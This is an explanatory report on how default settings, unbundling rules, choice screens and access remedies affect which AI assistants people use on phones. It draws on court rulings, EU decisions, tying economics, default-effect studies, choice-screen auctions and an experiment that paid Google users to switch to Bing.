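# Do unbundling and choice screens change which AI assistants people use?

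## How people come to use an assistant, and what the remedies try to change

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI, is a program that people talk or type to in ordinary language. It answers questions, drafts text and, increasingly, carries out tasks in other apps. Many phones, browsers and messaging apps come with an assistant, which gives the companies that control them some influence over which assistant people use. Regulators have started to limit that influence with remedies they earlier tried on web browsers and search engines.

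Holding down the side button on a new Samsung Galaxy phone opens Google's assistant, Gemini, instead of Samsung's own, Bixby. This has been the case since One UI 7, a version of Samsung's Android software, unless the owner changes the setting, according to Samsung's *Why does Gemini work instead of Bixby* (2025). On Google's own Pixel 9 and 10, holding the power button or saying "Hey Google" also opens Gemini, according to Google's online store. Gemini is the default on these phones, meaning the option that applies when the user does nothing. The button and the spoken wake word are access points, or ways for a person to start a service.

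Samsung may have given its button to Gemini, another company's product, partly for money. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in court that Google pays Samsung a fixed monthly sum for each device that comes with Gemini installed, plus a percentage of what Google earns from the app's subscriptions and ads (Nylen, *Google paid Samsung 'enormous sums' for Gemini AI app installs*). These payments are for installing the app, not specifically for the button, and Samsung might have preferred Gemini to Bixby even without them.

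Users have to go through the settings menu to switch back to Bixby. Setting up an assistant from a third company takes longer. To use Perplexity, an assistant from the company of the same name, on the Galaxy S26, users download the app, log in, and then follow six steps that end in a list of assistants (Samsung, 2026). Setting up the wake word "Hey, Perplexity" takes up to eight steps in a separate menu.

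Some phone settings complicate switching assistants. Samsung puts the choice of default assistant and the behaviour of the side button in separate menus, so a person who changes the assistant may need to change the button setting too, according to Samsung's *Use Gemini or Google Assistant on your Galaxy phone*. Android normally lists assistants alphabetically, but Android Authority's *Android may soon recommend you use an 'optimized' voice assistant* (2025) found that Samsung put Google's at the top with the label "AI assistant optimized for Galaxy". Google's support site warns that deleting the Gemini app does not by itself remove Gemini as the default; the owner must also open the settings and pick another assistant or "None".

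Buyers get Gemini without doing anything. Switching the side button to Perplexity takes only a few minutes, but a buyer has to want a different assistant, know the setting exists and go looking for it.

### The routes by which an assistant reaches people

A manufacturer can preinstall an assistant on its phones, but this is less useful if the app is in an app drawer that users don't open. Motorola agreed to preinstall Perplexity on its new phones, but without a place on the home screen or a wake word, according to Judge Amit Mehta's remedies opinion in the US government's search case against Google (Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*).

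The operating system's assistant slot is more valuable. This setting decides which app opens when the owner holds down the button or makes the matching gesture. On Android only one app can hold the slot at a time, which the economist Fiona Scott Morton treats as a central problem for rivals (*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, 2026). A downloaded app can take the slot. ChatGPT became able to do so in a test version in March 2025, though it still could not have a wake word, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT's latest update closes the gap against Gemini on Android* (2025).

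Other assistants come inside products that people already use for something else. Google has put Gemini into its Chrome browser, its Messages app and its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Changing a phone's default assistant doesn't affect any of these, so someone who switches the default to ChatGPT will still find Gemini in Gmail and has to turn it off there separately.

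Other people hear about an assistant and get it themselves. Even Gemini has to be downloaded on iPhones and older Pixels. This route is significant. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT, which no phone maker controls, handled more than eight times as many queries a day as the Gemini app.

An assistant can also arrive on a phone that its owner has had for years. For a long time, saying "Hey Google" on an Android phone opened Google Assistant, Google's older product. In August 2026 Google emailed users that it would begin removing Google Assistant from phones on 4 September, and that they would then be unable to switch back; Tom's Guide's *Google Assistant dies in September* quotes the message. By the end of that month the option to return was gone from the three phones that one reporter checked (Simons (2026), *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*). "Hey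 Google" calls up Gemini wherever Gemini is available, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*. So a person can use the same wake word on the same phone and get a different assistant without having chosen to switch.

The same assistant is often available in several ways. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, has its own app, and, as Android Authority noticed, can take Android's assistant slot. It is also common for one person to have several assistants. Economists call this multi-homing, the use of two or more competing services side by side. The Galaxy S26 makes this easy by offering Gemini, Bixby and Perplexity together and letting the owner choose which one the button opens. Scott Morton argues that people multi-home across assistants but not across phones. Most carry one device, so if an assistant works badly on it, they have no other phone to use it on.

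In its *Consultation* (2026) on how people choose a search engine, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes system defaults from chosen defaults. A phone maker, network operator or browser company sets a system default at the factory, while the user sets a chosen default on a choice screen or later in the settings. Gemini is a system default on the new Galaxy, but it would be a chosen default if the buyer looked at the alternatives and picked it. Counting the phones with Gemini on the button would not distinguish the two cases.

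A default also differs from tying, which means supplying one product only together with another, as Microsoft supplied Windows with its browser, Internet Explorer. Google would be tying if it refused to license its app store to a phone maker that would not also install Gemini. Paying the maker to install Gemini is different, because the maker can turn down the money and still have the app store. A buyer who holds down the phone's button to open Gemini can't tell which of these arrangements put it there.

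### The assistant and the model behind it

The underlying model is the trained AI system that produces an assistant's answers. The assistant is the product built around it, with a name, an app, a wake word and permission to read the owner's calendar. The two are easy to confuse, partly because companies often use one name for both. Google uses the name Gemini for its assistant and for the models behind it, including Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone.

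An assistant and the model behind it can come from different companies. Duck.ai, a chat service from the search company DuckDuckGo, lets people use ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, each from a different developer. Several assistants can also use the same model. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* guarantee rival assistants on Android phones the same access to Gemini Nano that Google's own services have. Someone could therefore switch from Gemini to a competitor and still read summaries generated by a Gemini model. Separate names on a settings page don't reliably show who built each assistant, either. Android Authority reported that Samsung revamped Bixby with Perplexity's help, so two of the three assistants on the Galaxy S26 have a supplier in common.

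### Three remedies

Unbundling requires a seller to offer its main product without the tied one, or to let users remove the tied one. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the search case contains an unbundling rule for assistants. Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini as a condition of a licence for its app store or any other Google app. It may not require the maker to keep rival AI products off the phone. It also may not make payment for placing one of its apps depend on the placement of another.

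The court still allows Google to pay Samsung to install Gemini, provided each agreement ends within a year. That rules out a contract of the length Fitzgerald described (at least two years), but not a series of shorter ones. Samsung has more freedom than before, but the person who buys the phone may notice no difference, because the rule applies to the agreement between the two companies and nobody has asked the buyer anything.

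A choice screen lists competing providers and has the user pick a default, usually while setting up the device. If the user must pick and no option is preselected, the design is called an active choice. Choice screens are already used for search engines, and the CMA's description of them shows that their effect depends heavily on design details. The screen that Google shows on many new Android phones in the UK lists up to 12 search engines, and the user's pick applies to the search box on the home screen and to Chrome. An older Google choice screen offered five, and picking one only downloaded its app without changing any defaults.

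A choice screen affects only the access points it covers. Google reserves Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the display, for its own search engine, regardless of any choice screen or setting. The designer of a choice screen for assistants would have to decide whether the user's choice applies to the side button, the wake word, the assistant in the browser, or all of them. If it applied only to the button, a buyer could pick Perplexity during set-up, then say "Hey Google" in the car and get Gemini.

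An access remedy gives rival products the same device functions as the platform's own product. In the EU, the legal basis is Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the law that sets duties for designated large platforms. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission used it to specify 11 Android features that Google must open to other companies' assistants for free, most of them by August 2027. The features include the home button, the wake word, and the ability to see what is on the screen and to act in other apps, for instance by sending a message. Google may not reserve these functions for the default assistant.

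The Commission's rule still lets phone makers install the apps they like, set defaults and earn money from doing so. Once it applies, the buyer's new Galaxy could still open Gemini at the first long press, but Perplexity or ChatGPT, if the buyer installs one of them, should work as well as Gemini does.

These remedies are not really substitutes for one another. Scott Morton, writing about the Commission's draft decision, finds it hard to see why anyone would want a rival assistant that cannot act inside their apps. If that is right, a choice screen without an access rule would offer people weaker alternatives, and it would often be sensible to keep the assistant they already had. An access rule on its own helps only the people who look for an alternative.

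### One question in three parts

Whether such remedies "work" is too loose a question to answer, because a remedy can succeed by one measure and do nothing by another.

The easiest effect to measure is whether a choice screen changes which assistant people pick, because the pick is a setting and the company that runs the screen can count it.

The assistant someone picks on a choice screen may not be the one they go on using. A buyer might pick Perplexity, dislike it and return to Gemini within a week. Another might keep Perplexity as the assistant that the phone's button opens but do all their work in the ChatGPT app. Use can also change while the default stays the same. Someone may start calling a second assistant by its own wake word once the phone allows it, and a count of defaults would miss that. Because people use several assistants side by side (multi-homing), the gap between what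 they pick and what they use is wider than it would be for a product that people use one at a time.

A choice screen can change which assistants people use without spreading use over more models. Suppose that out of 100 people, 80 use assistant A and 20 use assistant B, each with its own model. A choice screen then moves 30 of A's users to a new assistant, C, so A's share drops from 80% to 50%. But if C's makers license A's model, 80 people still use that model.

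How users are spread across AI models matters for oversight, meaning the ability of governments, auditors and the public to inspect AI systems in use, correct them and, if necessary, stop them. When nearly everyone's assistant runs on one model, inspectors have only one system to examine, but its faults affect nearly all users, and no authority can shut it down without cutting off most of them.

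## Theory: why a default holds, and when asking people to choose would loosen it

Someone who keeps the assistant that came with their phone may like it. Or they may never have thought about changing it, may wrongly believe the others are worse, or may find the settings menu too much trouble. A remedy that gets some of these people to switch will do nothing for the rest. Economists have studied the problem mainly for search engines, and much of their reasoning also applies to assistants.

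### Attention, beliefs and the cost of switching

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) models how people choose between Google and Bing. Each person starts with a default search engine and knows how good it is. They have only an impression of the other one, and learn its real quality by using it for a while. Some people never consider switching, which the model calls inattention. The others consider it from time to time, and switch if the improvement they expect is worth more to them than the time and effort of changing (the switching cost).

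The model gives the share of people who end up on the product that is not the default:

share = (1 − φ) × S(believed advantage − switching cost)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention, and S converts an average advantage into a share of people. Tastes differ, so a rival that most people think is worse still attracts a few. Only a small part of the switching cost enters the formula, because a person incurs it once and then benefits for as long as they keep the new product.

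In a hypothetical example, 30% of a phone's users would prefer a rival assistant if they knew it well, but only 5% believe they would. Only 20% of users ever think about which assistant to use, and they have the same tastes and beliefs as everyone else. Switching takes almost no effort.

| Situation | Calculation | Users on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% × 5% | 1% |
| Users learn the rival's true quality, nothing else changes | 20% × 30% | 6% |
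| A choice screen makes everyone attentive | 100% × 5% | 5% |
| Everyone tries the rival, then sees a choice screen | 100% × 30% | 30% |
| The rival becomes the default | 80% + (20% × 5%) | 81% |

Making everyone attentive adds four percentage points and correcting their beliefs adds five, but doing both adds 29. Most users have more than one reason to keep the default, so removing only one doesn't make them switch. Allcott and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the search market.

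The 81% in the last row are almost all people who never looked at the setting. The share would be 86% if the attentive users learned the rival's true quality by using it. Changing the default moves far more people than a choice screen does, but it would leave 56 of every 100 users with an assistant they like less than the one they started with, because 70% of the 80 inattentive users prefer the original.

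The remedies for assistants act on different parts of the formula. A choice screen removes inattention and the switching cost while the user is looking at it. It does not change beliefs, and few people will pick an assistant they have never heard of. Shortening the menus, such as the six steps Samsung requires of a Perplexity user, lowers only the switching cost, which helps people who already want to change.

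An access remedy improves the rival itself. Suppose opening the home button and wake word to rivals raised the share of users who would prefer the rival from 30% to 45%. As long as only 5% believe they would prefer it, 1% will still switch unaided and 5% will still choose it on a choice screen.

Unbundling changes who may set the default. The rival's share stays at 1% if Samsung keeps Gemini on the side button, and rises to 81% if Samsung gives the button to the rival. So the effect of unbundling on use depends almost entirely on which assistant the phone maker chooses as the default.

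Allcott and colleagues also consider making the rival the default for two weeks and then showing a choice screen. In the invented example, this would produce the 30% outcome without leaving inattentive people stuck with a product they dislike. It would be awkward to carry out because someone would have to decide which rival gets the two weeks, and with assistants there are several candidates.

Some of the model's assumptions fit assistants less well than search engines. Nobody in the model tries a rival out of curiosity, because everyone is sure their impression is right, but many people have tried ChatGPT just because others were talking about it. The model also assumes that people never overrate the alternative. If they do overrate a famous rival, it would lose users once they tried it.

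The 81% also depends on inattention being a fixed trait. People might ignore the choice only because little is at stake. They would then start paying attention if someone replaced their assistant with one they disliked, and many would switch back. Allcott and colleagues reject this explanation for search because many people in their experiment who changed their default for a small payment did not change it back.

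### Why a company would tie

These frictions explain why users stay with a built-in product, but not why a company would insist on building it in. American courts long condemned tying because they reasoned that a monopolist could use its power in one market to take over another. Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) calls this the "leverage theory". Chicago School economists objected that a monopolist would gain nothing from doing so, because it can already collect all the available profit in its own market.

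Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, explain the objection with prices. Suppose buyers will pay $100 for an operating system with an assistant, and supplying the assistant costs $10. Leaving aside the cost of the operating system, the company earns $90 by selling the two together. It could instead charge $90 for the operating system and $10 for the assistant, and still earn $90 from every buyer, including those who choose a rival's assistant. If the rival's assistant is better, buyers will value the operating system more, and the company may be able to charge more for it. The company therefore has no reason to drive the rival out, so if it ties the two products anyway, the likely motive is efficiency.

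This argument holds only if everyone who uses the assistant also needs the operating system. Whinston, as Carlton and Waldman recount, showed that when some users don't, a tie can drive out a rival and reduce competition. Some people use an assistant on devices that run other software. If a tie takes so many of the rival's customers that the rival can't cover its fixed costs, it closes, and the monopolist faces less competition for those people too.

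The argument also leaves out future competition. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) showed that a monopolist can protect its first product by tying a second one to it. Suppose a rival could build an assistant for $10 million and, a year later, an operating system for another $5 million. It expects to earn $6 million from the assistant in the first year and $12 million from both products in the second, so it would earn $18 million on an outlay of $15 million. If a tie shuts the assistant out in the first year, the rival would earn only $12 million, which is less than its costs. It therefore builds neither product, and the monopolist avoids a competing operating system.

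In a presentation to the US Justice Department, Waldman said that this reasoning "in some sense" formalises the government's argument in the Microsoft case, where the threat to Windows came from Netscape's browser. An assistant could pose a similar threat to a search engine or an app store. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question may not search Google for the answer, and someone whose assistant books a taxi may not care which taxi app is on their phone.

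Carlton and Waldman's 2005 article adds a case in which customers later upgrade and find it costly to change supplier. The firm that makes the first sale then has an advantage in later ones, so a monopolist may tie to win that first sale. An assistant that remembers its user's habits could give its supplier this kind of advantage.

A tie can also deny rivals the users they need to make their products worth using. In *Tying with Network Effects*, Choi, Jeon and Whinston (2025) study products that become more valuable as more people use them. Their mechanism is easiest to follow with numbers, which are again invented.

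In a hypothetical market, a company has a monopoly on office software, which one customer values at $15 and another at $10. It charges both $10, so it fails to capture $5 of the software's value to the first customer. The company also makes a chat program worth $3 to a customer who is its only user, and a rival makes one worth $4. Either program is worth $2 more to each customer if both customers use it. When the company sells its products separately, both customers choose the rival's chat program because it is better.

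Now the company sells the two only as a bundle, for $10.50, and customers can't use both chat programs. The keener customer gets $7.50 of value from the bundle even if the other customer goes elsewhere. The rival's program would give only $6, even if it were free and the other customer used it, so the keener customer buys the bundle. The other customer now gets $4.50 from the bundle, against $4 from using the rival's program alone, and buys it too. The company earns $21 instead of $20, and the better chat program has no users.

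The mechanism can work even when nothing threatens the company's main monopoly and the rival stays in business. For products that people use together, such as a phone's software and its assistant, Choi and colleagues find that it works only if the monopolist's main product has an inferior alternative. They regard other Android app stores as inferior alternatives to Google's. In their account, tying the search app to the app store secured part of the search market for Google, which made rival search engines worse.

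A tie does not prove any of these motives. In *Why Tie A Product Consumers Do Not Use?*, Carlton, Gans and Waldman (2007) describe a motive other than efficiency, price discrimination or exclusion that can lead a monopolist to tie a product its customers don't use. Carlton and Waldman also doubt that courts can weigh a tie's harms against its benefits with any precision, and they recommend great caution even where harm is possible in theory. This suggests that one can infer little about Google's purpose or the effect on rivals from the mere presence of Gemini on a phone.

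### Whether more users make a better assistant

The argument that defaults deny rivals scale depends on a feedback loop in which users generate data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. If the loop is strong, a small default effect grows into a large one.

Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, puts this into a formula. With the platforms' advertising held fixed, becoming the default raises a search engine's share of users by

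σ / 2(t − η)

where σ is the switching cost, t measures how strongly people's tastes divide them between the two products, and η is the rate at which a product improves as its share grows. With σ at 0.1, t at 1 and no learning from users, the default is worth 5 percentage points. If η rises to 0.8, the same small switching cost is worth 25 points. If the products then become more distinct, so that t is 2, the effect falls back to about 4 points.

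Hovenkamp also finds that a default's effect on competition depends on who holds it and how widely. A dominant firm's defaults across most devices discourage rivals from entering and investing, but a smaller firm's default on a single browser can have the opposite effect, because it forces the dominant firm to compete harder everywhere. A ban on all payments for defaults would therefore also remove one way for a smaller assistant to gain its first users.

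Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to measure how search data affects result quality. For a year, they followed 43,991 search phrases that were new to Bing, tracking how often people clicked the top result as searches for each phrase accumulated. They counted only the gains that came from Bing changing its top result, because click rates could also rise if different people began searching for the phrase.

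Each doubling of data raised Bing's rate of clicks on the top result by a roughly fixed amount, an estimated half a percentage point. Access to all of Google's data would raise that rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the simulation, this left Google's market share unchanged after rounding, partly because people who never use Bing wouldn't notice that it had improved.

This result counts against the CMA's 2020 worry that choice screens could not do much until rivals had more search data. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that it is less certain than the rest of the study, because they estimated it only from new phrases and had to extrapolate to common ones.

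The loop is probably weaker still for assistants. A search engine uses past clicks to learn which page satisfies people who type a particular phrase. A language model can answer a new question using what it learned from a large amount of text. According to the Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, developers trained many of the leading models on publicly available data. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) list computing power, talent and data as the key inputs. A company can buy computing power and hire talent before it has any users, though the expense keeps out most firms.

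However, the Mercatus Center also notes that developers may need larger and more varied sets of human feedback, such as users' ratings of answers, to refine complex models. Records of an assistant's attempts to book a table or send a message might be useful in the same way, and a default on millions of phones would supply many of them. There is little direct evidence on how much such data matters. ICLE, a research centre that is sceptical of treating data as a barrier to entry, says there is scant evidence for data network effects in general. That is too strong for search, where Allcott and colleagues find a small effect.

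*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes between learning from all of a product's users together and learning about one user from that person's own history. Search engines mostly learn in the first way. An assistant that remembers a person's family, diary and writing style does a good deal of the second. This kind of learning doesn't make the assistant better for strangers, so a new assistant can compete fairly for people who have not yet settled on one. But it makes switching harder for people who have, and harder still the more they use their assistant. A choice screen would therefore have more effect when someone sets up their first assistant than when they replace a phone they have had for three years.

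General use probably improves assistants less than it improves search engines, so a default should matter less through that route. Learning about each user could make up some of the difference.

### Who gets a place on the choice screen

A choice screen can help only the products it lists. From March 2020, Google's choice screen on new Android phones in Europe listed Google and three other search engines, which Google selected through an auction in each country. Each bidder stated how much it would pay each time a user picked it. The three highest bidders won, and each paid the fourth-highest bid for every user who chose it (Decarolis and Li, 2022, *Competition, Defaults, and Antitrust Remedies in Digital Search*).

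Ostrovsky (2020), in *Choice Screen Auctions*, showed that who wins a place on the screen can depend on whether search engines pay per install or per appearance. Suppose two search engines bid for one place. A earns $10 from each user who installs it, and 10% of the people who see it on the screen will choose it. B earns $20 per user, but only 1% will choose it. An appearance is therefore worth $1 to A and 20 cents to B, so A can outbid B if they pay per appearance, while B can outbid A if they pay per install.

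If bidders pay per appearance, A wins, and 10% of users leave the platform's own search engine. If they pay per installation, A will bid at most $10 and B up to $20, so B wins and only 1% of users leave. B's unpopularity doesn't weaken its bid, because it pays only for the users it gets. The platform benefits, since 99% of users stay with its own search engine.

The difference between charging per appearance and charging per installation grows with the number of bidders. In Ostrovsky's basic model, where popularity and revenue per user vary independently, the winner of a two-bidder auction has on average a 61% chance of being chosen if bidders pay per appearance, and 50% if they pay per installation. As more bidders compete, the 61% rises towards 100%, while the 50% stays the same.

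Search engines can also change their products to suit the auction, for instance by showing more advertisements, which raises revenue per user but puts some users off. Ostrovsky models this as a fixed budget that each bidder divides between popularity and revenue. A bidder that pays per appearance puts half into popularity however many competitors it has. A bidder that pays per installation puts in 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of bidders, so it puts in a third when there are two bidders and a tenth when there are nine. As the number of bidders paying per installation grows, the share of users who choose a rival falls towards zero.

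The 2020 auctions went much as this analysis suggests. Google held four rounds in 31 countries, 124 auctions in all, and a search engine called info.com won a place in every one. Its app had about 100,000 installations worldwide and 74 user reviews. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine with more than 10 million installations and the highest user rating of the group, won in every country in the first two rounds, in four countries in the third, and in one in the fourth. DuckDuckGo said it had been "priced out" because it earns less per search by not exploiting its users. Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, refused to bid in the first round and won only twice after that.

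Across the ten winners, Ostrovsky found no meaningful correlation between an app's installations and the number of auctions it won. That fits the basic model, in which popularity does not affect who wins. The installation figures are worldwide, so they are only a rough guide to popularity in any one country. Ostrovsky also had no direct evidence that search engines added advertisements so they could bid more.

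Google dropped the auction after further talks with the European Commission, and its share of mobile searches had hardly changed by then. Places on the screen have been free since September 2021. The screen lists the five most popular search engines in each country at the top, with up to seven others below them. Ostrovsky argues that Google could have fixed the auction instead of scrapping it, by multiplying each bid by the estimated chance that users would choose the bidder. Search engines already do this when they sell advertising space.

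In terms of the earlier formula, the auction made users attentive but showed them mostly names they had no reason to believe in. A choice screen for assistants could fail in the same way. Some assistants earn much more per user than others, through subscriptions or advertising, and an auction in which providers pay per installation would favour the high earners whether or not anyone wanted them.

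### When people use several assistants

Most of these models assume that each person uses one product. Hovenkamp assumes this outright, and Allcott and colleagues count the few people who use both search engines as users of whichever they use more. The assumption is less accurate for assistants, which people often use side by side.

In an extension of their model, Choi and colleagues let some customers use two rival products at no cost (multi-homing). The advantage a company gets from tying shrinks in proportion to the share of customers who can do this. If 60% can, the advantage is 40% of its former size, and if everyone can, it disappears. Phones don't quite meet that last condition, because anyone can install a second assistant's app but Android's assistant slot holds only one. A tie or a default can therefore still matter there.

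Multi-homing also lets people learn about a rival without changing their default. Someone who uses the ChatGPT app every day has a good idea of how it compares with Gemini. In the invented example, such experience would move the share of users who believe they prefer the rival from 5% towards 30%, and a choice screen could then change the default for nearly 30% of users. But many of them would already be using the rival through its app, so use would change less than the default settings.

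Visible differences between products weaken a default further. In Hovenkamp's formula, the default effect falls as the products become more distinct. Choi and colleagues find that a tie captures only part of the market when customers strongly prefer the rival's product, because winning over the last of them costs too much.

The theory suggests that defaults should hold best for short requests made through the button or the wake word, such as setting a timer, where most assistants give much the same result and opening another app takes longer than the task. They should also hold for people who have never tried a second assistant. They should be weakest for long tasks such as drafting or programming, where a person soon notices a poor answer and can easily switch to another app.

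## Experiments: what people do when the default is changed or a choice is forced

In theory, the strength of a default depends on how many people think about the choice, what they believe about the alternatives and how much effort it takes to switch. Researchers can measure these factors in experiments by changing the default for one group, making a second group choose, leaving a third alone, and recording what everyone uses. Several teams have done this with search engines and browsers. Much more research covers defaults in other areas, such as pensions and organ donation.

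### Defaults outside software

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt in to something with people who got it unless they opted out. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the studies where people either took the option or didn't, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

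The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets and no clear effect in ten, and in two it made people less likely to choose the default option. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and better when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. People could easily read Samsung's label for Google's assistant, "AI assistant optimized for Galaxy", as a recommendation.

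The average effect across published studies will be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that studies with large effects seemed to be missing instead. Adjusting for them raised the average to 0.80, but they advise caution because such checks are less reliable when results vary this much.

Later work on nudges gives more reason for doubt. A nudge changes how a choice looks without removing any options, and setting a default is one example. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed a large collection of nudge studies. Correcting for unpublished failures cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group where defaults belong, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending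 on the method. Both adjusted figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also got averages close to zero from the same data, but they name defaults as an exception. Their evidence for the exception is the 2019 meta-analysis itself, so it adds no independent support. The corrections are also open to dispute because, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), both rely on the assumption that true effects spread evenly around their average, which implies many unpublished negative results that may not exist. Defaults probably do have sizeable effects in many settings, but 27 points is a poor guide to the effect in a new setting.

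That figure also doesn't directly measure the effect of choice screens. A choice screen forces people to choose, and Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default with a forced choice.

The best-known examples are also unlike software. In countries where people are organ donors unless they opt out, sign-up rates are in the high nineties, and they are far lower where people must opt in. But someone who signs up as a donor never finds out whether the other option would have suited them better, while someone with a poor assistant may learn from daily use that another would.

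Pensions are a closer comparison because people save for years, and the effect of a pension default shrinks over time. Laibson and Beshears (2024) report that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income in nine American workplace pension plans. Only 39% of employees whose contributions were due to rise by default let the first increase happen. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, attribute the modest effect partly to people leaving their jobs and withdrawing the money.

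The time people take to decide may also matter. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, the default had a bigger advantage when people decided quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. Many people rush through the set-up screens of a new phone, so a default there might have more effect than one they see when they have more time.

### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on software defaults and used it to estimate their model of the search market. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop and laptop users through Prolific, an online survey platform. 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched often enough, had one usual search engine and kept the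 extension installed to the end. About 96% of them used Google.

The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups.

| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control (52 people) | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice (149) | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through setting it | 2.5% |
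| Paid trial (1,059) | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change (136) | Offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | about 40% |

The last two figures include people who turned down the money.

Making people choose had little effect. Bing's share in the active choice group rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. In a group of 149, that is a gain of about two people, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as four or five percentage points. Even a five-point gain would leave Google with almost all of its users.

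Active choice had a larger effect on people who started with Bing, raising Google's share among them from 3.8% to 18%. This group had only 32 people, so the figure is rough, but the direction makes sense. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, and some Edge users had apparently never changed it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that choice screens on every device might increase Google's overall share.

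The paid trial showed that many people's preferences were weak. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31%. Offering $10 brought it to 64% and $25 to 74%, so a sizeable minority still would not leave Google at the highest payment.

After the two weeks, the researchers asked these people which search engine they wanted and guided them through the settings again. Of those who had switched, 33% chose to stay with Bing. People who accept money to try something may be more open to it than others, so comparing whole groups is fairer. Both the paid-trial group and the active choice group had made an active choice, but only the paid-trial group had been using Bing. Bing ended with 22% of searches in the paid-trial group and 2.5% in the active choice group.

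In a follow-up survey of those who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, 57% said they had got used to it, and only 5% said they had always wanted to use it. Before the trial, Google users rated Bing's overall quality far below Google's, and two weeks of using Bing closed about a third of the gap.

For some participants, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page without notifying them. These people rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower after the trial than before it. So Google users had expected Bing to be only slightly better than it was with its results reversed. The reversal lowered Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a loss of nine points.

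Trying the other search engine led more people to choose Bing, but not Google. Bing users already knew what Google was like, and when the researchers paid them to try it, about as many chose it afterwards as in the group that simply made a choice.

In the default change group, 81% accepted the $10. Among them, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those still using Bing why they had stayed, 38% said they wanted to. Another 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

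People in the paid trial had two weeks to get to like Bing, while those in the default change group had to use it for only two days. Yet among those who took the money and met its conditions, Bing ended with 35% of searches in the paid trial, compared with 46% among those who accepted the default change. This is probably because the researchers made people in the trial decide again but didn't remind the others. From differences like this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, with a margin of error from 20% to 41%, and that the switching cost is below one cent.

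The switching cost may be higher on phones, which the experiment did not cover. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and people who answer surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Weighting the sample to match American computer users by age, income and education changed the main results little, but it can't correct for that willingness.

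Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google. Microsoft also supplied Bing data for the research.

The experiment also lasted only two months, which is too short to show what happens when people buy a new computer or when a company spends years asking them to return. Bing's share in the default change group did level off after about four weeks, which suggests that most of the people who were going to switch back had done so by then.

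### From the experiment to the market

Allcott and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate policies for the whole US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only search engines. The dollar figures are estimates of how much better or worse off the average user would be each year.

| Simulated situation | Google's share | Gain or loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | – |
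| Choice screen on Chrome only | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Active choice on Chrome and Edge | 89.1% | +$5.47 |
| Users know how good both products are | 79.7% | +$0.32 |
| Users know this, pay attention and switch without effort | 75.8% | +$5.92 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |

A choice screen can benefit users without reducing concentration. If everyone had to choose, Google's share would rise slightly, because more Edge users would move to Google than Chrome users to Bing. Users would gain $5.47 each, nearly as much as if every obstacle disappeared. Almost all of the gain would go to Edge users who prefer Google and have never changed the default.

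By contrast, if Bing were the default everywhere, Google would lose 39 points and the average user would be $73 a year worse off, because many inattentive people would be left with a search engine they like much less. The size of the loss to users is uncertain because it depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody values their preferred search engine at more than $25 per fortnight, the largest payment they offered. With a limit of $50, the loss is about $110 a year.

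The delayed choice screen looks best on these numbers. It lowers Google's share by 15 points while leaving users about as well off, since two weeks of using Bing correct their low expectations of it and the screen then lets them switch away. The tiny gain of $0.06 depends on how often people have to repeat this process, which is once every six years in the simulation.

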